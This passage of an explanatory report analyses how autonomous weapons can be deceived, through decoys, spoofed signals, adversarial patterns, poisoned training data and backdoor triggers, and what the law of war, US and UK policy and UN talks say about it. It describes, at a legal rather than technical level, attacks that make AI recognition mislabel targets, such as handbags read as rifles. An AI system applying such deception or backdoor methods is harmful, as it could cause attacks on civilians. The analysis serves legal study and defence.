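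The wider process can also make a precise weapon more dangerous. CNA reports that, for one period of the war in Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their good cameras. CNA attributes this to a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information. In Uruzgan, the analysts watching the video had reported children, but the ground force that had to decide never received the report. Better recognition software would not have fixed that failure. Work hopes that AI will reduce misidentification. However, in *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) investigated early American targeting AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars and found no evidence that the AI reduced harm.

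Safeguards before launch partly solve the communications dilemma, because planners can check an area, a target list and the positions of friendly units before the enemy has any link to jam. These safeguards cannot protect against a deception that begins after launch. They also fail together if they rely on the same corrupted source, such as a hacked database that supplies both the planners' map and the drone's list of friendly positions. CNA studied accidents, in which nobody was trying to defeat several safeguards at once.

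CNA also suggests using autonomous weapons first in easier environments, such as the deep sea, and moving to harder ones as militaries gain experience. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but a few years of use there would provide little evidence of how a weapon copes with deception if no enemy had yet tried to deceive it.

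## What law and military policy require

When an enemy tricks an autonomous weapon into attacking the wrong target, both the side that deceived it and the side that launched it have legal duties. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty and the United States is not, but many of its rules are also customary law, which applies to every state.

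### Ruses, perfidy and emblems

Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful. Article 37 of the protocol permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy or make them act recklessly. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A soldier commits perfidy by leading an enemy to believe that the law of war protects someone and then betraying that belief, for instance by raising a white flag and shooting the troops who come to accept the surrender.

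*Ruses and Perfidy*, a textbook chapter, says that perfidy has been a codified war crime since 1907 but is rarely prosecuted. It also says that pretending to be wounded is not perfidy, but Article 37 lists it as an example.

Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross and other protective emblems and signals. Article 39 prohibits using the enemy's flags, military emblems, insignia or uniforms during an attack, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. Lawyers disagree about how far Article 39 extends. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) describes a narrow reading, which forbids enemy insignia only in support of an attack, and a broad one, which also forbids using them for protection.

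### Applying the rules to four deceptions

A dummy tank is a lawful ruse, since Article 37 names decoys. If a drone hits the dummy, the drone's owner is still the attacker. Kwik (2024) points out in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that a bomb that misses because of misdirection is still an attack by the side that dropped it. The dummy's builders still have to take care to spare civilians, so they should not put it beside an apartment block when an empty field would do.

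Fighting in a captured tank is lawful too, but a crew that left the enemy's markings on it during an attack would break Article 39. If they were only driving it back to their own lines, the narrow reading would allow the markings and the broad reading might not. Article 39 does not cover the tank's silhouette, which is not a flag, emblem or uniform. A crew can therefore obey the law by painting over the old insignia, and a weapon that recognises only the tank's model can still mistake them for a friend.

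A false IFF reply makes an aircraft appear friendly rather than legally protected, so it does not seem to invite the kind of trust that perfidy betrays. Kwik quotes an expert manual on air and missile warfare that lists "false electronic, optical or acoustic means to deceive the enemy" among lawful ruses, and a false reply fits that description. It is not settled whether an electronic code could count as an enemy emblem under Article 39, because the emblem rules were written for physical objects. If the reply imitated a civilian airliner's and the aircraft then attacked, its crew would be feigning civilian status, which is perfidy.

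A signal that imitates a medical vehicle's is unlawful under Article 38 even if nobody uses it to attack and nobody believes it. The Lieber Institute article concludes that this is true whether the signal deceives a person or a machine. It is less clear whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy, because Article 37 refers to the confidence "of an adversary". Kwik, who co-wrote the Lieber Institute article, thinks "adversary" means a human, since a machine only executes its programming.

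These interpretations leave a gap. An enemy could paint a rocket launcher with a pattern that means nothing to people but makes a drone's software label it an ambulance. The launcher carries no red cross, so Article 38 may not apply. If only a human's confidence counts, Article 37 may not apply either. Yet the pattern has the same effect as a painted red cross, and armies that learn of it may program their weapons to give the label "ambulance" less weight, which would endanger real ambulances. Kwik suggests that intent to abuse the law would be easier to establish if the enemy chose a protected label than if it would have accepted any label other than "soldier".

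### When the deceiver becomes an attacker

The most dangerous deceptions make a weapon attack people other than its intended targets. Kwik imagines an army making an autonomous weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that it fires at shoppers instead of soldiers. The law must determine who counts as the attacker in such a case, because most of the duties that protect civilians fall on the attacker.

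A printed pattern is not violent in itself. But many lawyers already treat a cyber operation as an attack if it foreseeably causes death, injury or damage, and Kwik applies the same test to patterns and poisoned data. The result depends on what the deceiver wanted or could foresee:

| Aim of the deception | Is the deceiver an attacker, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|
| Make the weapon attack its owner's forces | Yes |
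| Make it attack civilians | Yes, and possibly a war criminal |
| Make it attack more objects, whatever they are | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it less accurate in general | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it overlook targets | Usually not |

A deceiver who counts as an attacker must verify the targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and take precautions such as using the pattern only when few civilians are nearby. Other deceivers have lighter duties. They must take constant care to spare civilians, and may not use a pattern that will obviously make a weapon attack indiscriminately in a crowded street, but they do not have to calculate whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

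Kwik goes further here than the Oslo Manual, a non-binding statement of the law that a group of experts published in 2020. Under the manual, a hacker who takes control of a weapon or chooses its targets is responsible for what it attacks. A hacker who only foresees that interfering will make the weapon indiscriminate may breach the general duty of care, but does not take on an attacker's duties. Kwik would treat this second hacker as an attacker too, because the weapon's owner often cannot discover the interference in time to protect anyone.

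Foreseeability is a good reason to hold whoever makes a hidden pattern responsible, but it is hard to limit that reasoning to hidden patterns. A wooden tank also foreseeably draws fire, and if a drone has no data link, nobody is watching who might notice that the tank is fake. Kwik limits the test to countermeasures designed to exploit AI. If foreseeability alone were enough, building an ordinary decoy could carry all the legal duties that apply to an attack.

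Kwik considers backdoors the most likely of these methods to count as attacks, because an enemy can choose when to display the trigger. Someone who poisons training pictures can rarely predict where and when an army will use the finished weapon.

The weapon's owner keeps some duties even if the deceiver is the attacker or has broken the law. The owner must monitor the weapon, intervene if it endangers civilians, and make it resistant to deceptions that the owner could foresee and identify. Kwik also urges armies to keep records, because probably only the owner can work out what went wrong.

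### A protective signal that weapons can check

A painted red cross protects a vehicle only if the attacker can see it. Some armies use the same armoured vehicle to carry troops and casualties, and a low-resolution sensor may not distinguish one use from the other. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) proposes an emblem that several kinds of sensor could recognise, with a digital certificate to show that it is genuine. A trusted body would issue the certificates and could revoke misused ones. The paper suggests the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which already has a central role with the traditional emblem.

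The technical obstacles look manageable. A standard certificate takes up one or two kilobytes, while a QR code holds two and a simple radio tag holds one, so engineers might have to shorten the certificate.

Misuse is a harder problem. An emblem that automatically halts an attack gives anyone who fakes or steals it a large advantage, and Hinck and colleagues expect the temptation to misuse it to be greater than with painted emblems. Misuse of a radio signal would also be harder to document, because people cannot see or photograph it. A captured ambulance might carry a working certificate, which would be as hard to revoke in time as the keys in a captured IFF set. A printed code would be even easier to abuse, since anyone could copy it onto a tank.

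Jamming could block a genuine emblem's signal, so weapons should not treat a missing signal as evidence of hostility, as with IFF. Broadcasting also reveals a vehicle's position, so Hinck and colleagues prefer short-range tags or visual emblems for ambulances. Governments would have to agree to fit receivers to their weapons and to obey the signal. The ICRC has a related project for computer networks, the Authenticated Digital Emblem. According to the Lieber Institute, it was recently tested at a NATO cyber defence exercise.

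### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. This duty is also customary law. The drafters considered an absolute duty to identify targets correctly but rejected it as unrealistic, so an attacker who makes an honest mistake after a proper check has not broken the rule.

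The duty is meant to protect civilians and others whom the law shields. It does little to protect the attacker's own troops, because hitting them by accident is not generally a breach of the law of war. Protection against friendly fire has to come mainly from military policy.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides verification into four tasks:

1. gathering information about the possible target;
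2. assessing how reliable that information is;
3. deciding whether the target is one that the law allows the attacker to strike;
4. confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the other checks.

Deception can defeat any of these. For example, a false track corrupts the initial information, and a false position can defeat the final confirmation by sending the weapon to an object that nobody checked.

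### Can a commander finish the check before launch?

Sari argues that the duty concerns the particular object under attack rather than its category. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but that does not settle whether the object in front of a drone's camera is a launcher or a lorry. Sari supports this reading with the treaty's wording, its drafting history, national manuals and court judgments. For instance, when the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it looked for credible intelligence supporting the specific target and found none.

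If a commander sends a drone to find launchers by itself, there is no particular object to verify at activation, so Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty to verify targets at that point. The remaining checks have to happen after launch. The weapon can either perform them, send a person enough information to do so, or break off when it meets a situation it cannot assess. The same applies to judging whether civilian harm would be excessive, since that depends on the actual target and its surroundings.

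In Sari's view, this does not make such weapons unlawful, because Article 57 does not require a human to perform each task. Other things being equal, people must take part if they can feasibly check targets more reliably than the machine. But if involving them would take too much time and the machine is good enough, an army could delegate all four tasks to it.

The ICRC holds that only people can decide whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they have to judge every possible strike beforehand, across the whole area and period in which the weapon operates. The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on target types, area and time. Sari also cites the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, who accepts that planners can be far from an attack in time and place if they set the weapon's parameters and ensure that it has the information to apply them.

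Sari objects that the ICRC's principle, applied consistently, would outlaw every weapon that selects its own targets. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

The ICRC could answer that a commander can sometimes verify every possible target in advance. If reliable intelligence shows that all the submarines in a patch of deep sea are hostile, the commander has verified each one before a mine detects it. This answer is reasonable as long as the area the weapon searches contains only what the commander expected. Deception undermines that assumption, for example when false navigation signals send a drone to search a different area.

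Sari's approach is also vulnerable to deception because the final check may rely on evidence that the enemy has corrupted. Sari considers the verification left to the Harpy modest, since the weapon recognises a target by the radar emission that defines the category. But if an intruder had added an airport's radar to the Harpy's target library, the weapon would confirm the match and attack. Sari is more cautious about weapons modelled on Israel's SPICE-250 bomb, which recognise targets by learned features. An enemy can imitate those features, which are only proxies for the facts that matter legally.

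### What is feasible when deception is expected

Feasible precautions are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, considering both military and humanitarian factors. The circumstances a commander may weigh include danger to scouts, a shortage of reconnaissance aircraft and known enemy deception. Under the air and missile warfare manual, attackers should consider possible disinformation when they judge their sources. Denmark's military manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. A second drone with the same recognition software would add little under that standard.

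States also differ on how certain an attacker must be. Sari reports that Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". In the earlier example, the possibility that an intruder controlled the radar cut the odds that a "hostile" label was correct from about 22 to 1 to 3.6 to 1. If the vehicles at risk were civilian instead of friendly, the chance that the target was lawful would fall from 96 to 78 per cent. A 78 per cent chance would still pass Norway's test, taken literally, but probably not France's.

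The duty to do everything feasible demands more of an army that has better options. A drone crew that expects decoys and has time to look again should do so, but a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile may not have time for a second look. An army that learned a target list had been stolen and kept launching drones with unchanged software would struggle to argue that it had done everything feasible.

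Preparation before the war also matters. Kwik thinks it is easier to fault an army that recklessly approves models built from unsafe data than one that takes all reasonable care but still falls victim to a sophisticated backdoor.

### American and British policy

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Sari cited the version of 25 January 2023 as current in August 2026. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander's choice of area, time and target types can meet this requirement in some circumstances, so a person does not have to approve every attack.

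Several of the directive's other requirements bear directly on deception:

- Tests must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures.
- The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area that its commanders intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator.
- Designers must reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, and the definition of a failure includes those that result from jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyberattacks.
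- Hardware and software need protection against tampering and hacking, in proportion to the harm that could follow.

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. This definition covers friendly troops, whom Article 57 largely leaves out. The directive has no separate rule for equipment that both sides use, so an army would have to deal with captured tanks through testing, target lists and orders.

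The requirement to test against adaptive adversaries is only as useful as testers' ability to imitate them, and the Pentagon's testing office has warned that it lacks the facilities and expertise to do so. Policy may also change as the Pentagon reorganises. It is now preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command. In July, Tan (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

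Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". According to Sari, the ministry's manual on the law of armed conflict assigns responsibility for precautions to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier, and requires constant review of target lists.

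### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the resulting draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

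The draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari analyses, would require human judgment and control over these weapons, but not constant direct control. The appropriate level would depend on the weapon and the situation. A human would have to ensure "assessment of legal obligations", and responsibility could not pass to a machine. Sari notes that this wording could mean either that a human must make every legal assessment or that a human must answer for assessments a machine helps to make. Several delegations called context-appropriate control too vague.

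In September the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November, a majority of members backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, writes that the text weakened over the final night. At about two in the morning it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

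The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument by consensus. States will decide later whether it is binding. Jurist reports the main positions:

- The United States preferred voluntary, non-binding norms.
- Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons and raised procedural objections.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.
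- The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and called again for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". It keeps the talks going, but Russia, the United States or any other member can still block a binding text.

The UN text that deals most directly with deception is a set of guiding principles from 2019. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire autonomous weapons should consider physical security, "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risk that terrorist groups will acquire the weapons. Physical security and acquisition by terrorists nearly cover capture, but the principle is not binding and does not address misidentification.

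The June 2026 provisions that Sari discusses say that a weapon's critical functions should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but they do not mention spoofing or capture. A binding version of that requirement might cover spoofing indirectly, because a weapon that routinely accepted forged signals could hardly count as reliable. It would help less with captured equipment, which can mislead even a reliable recognition system.
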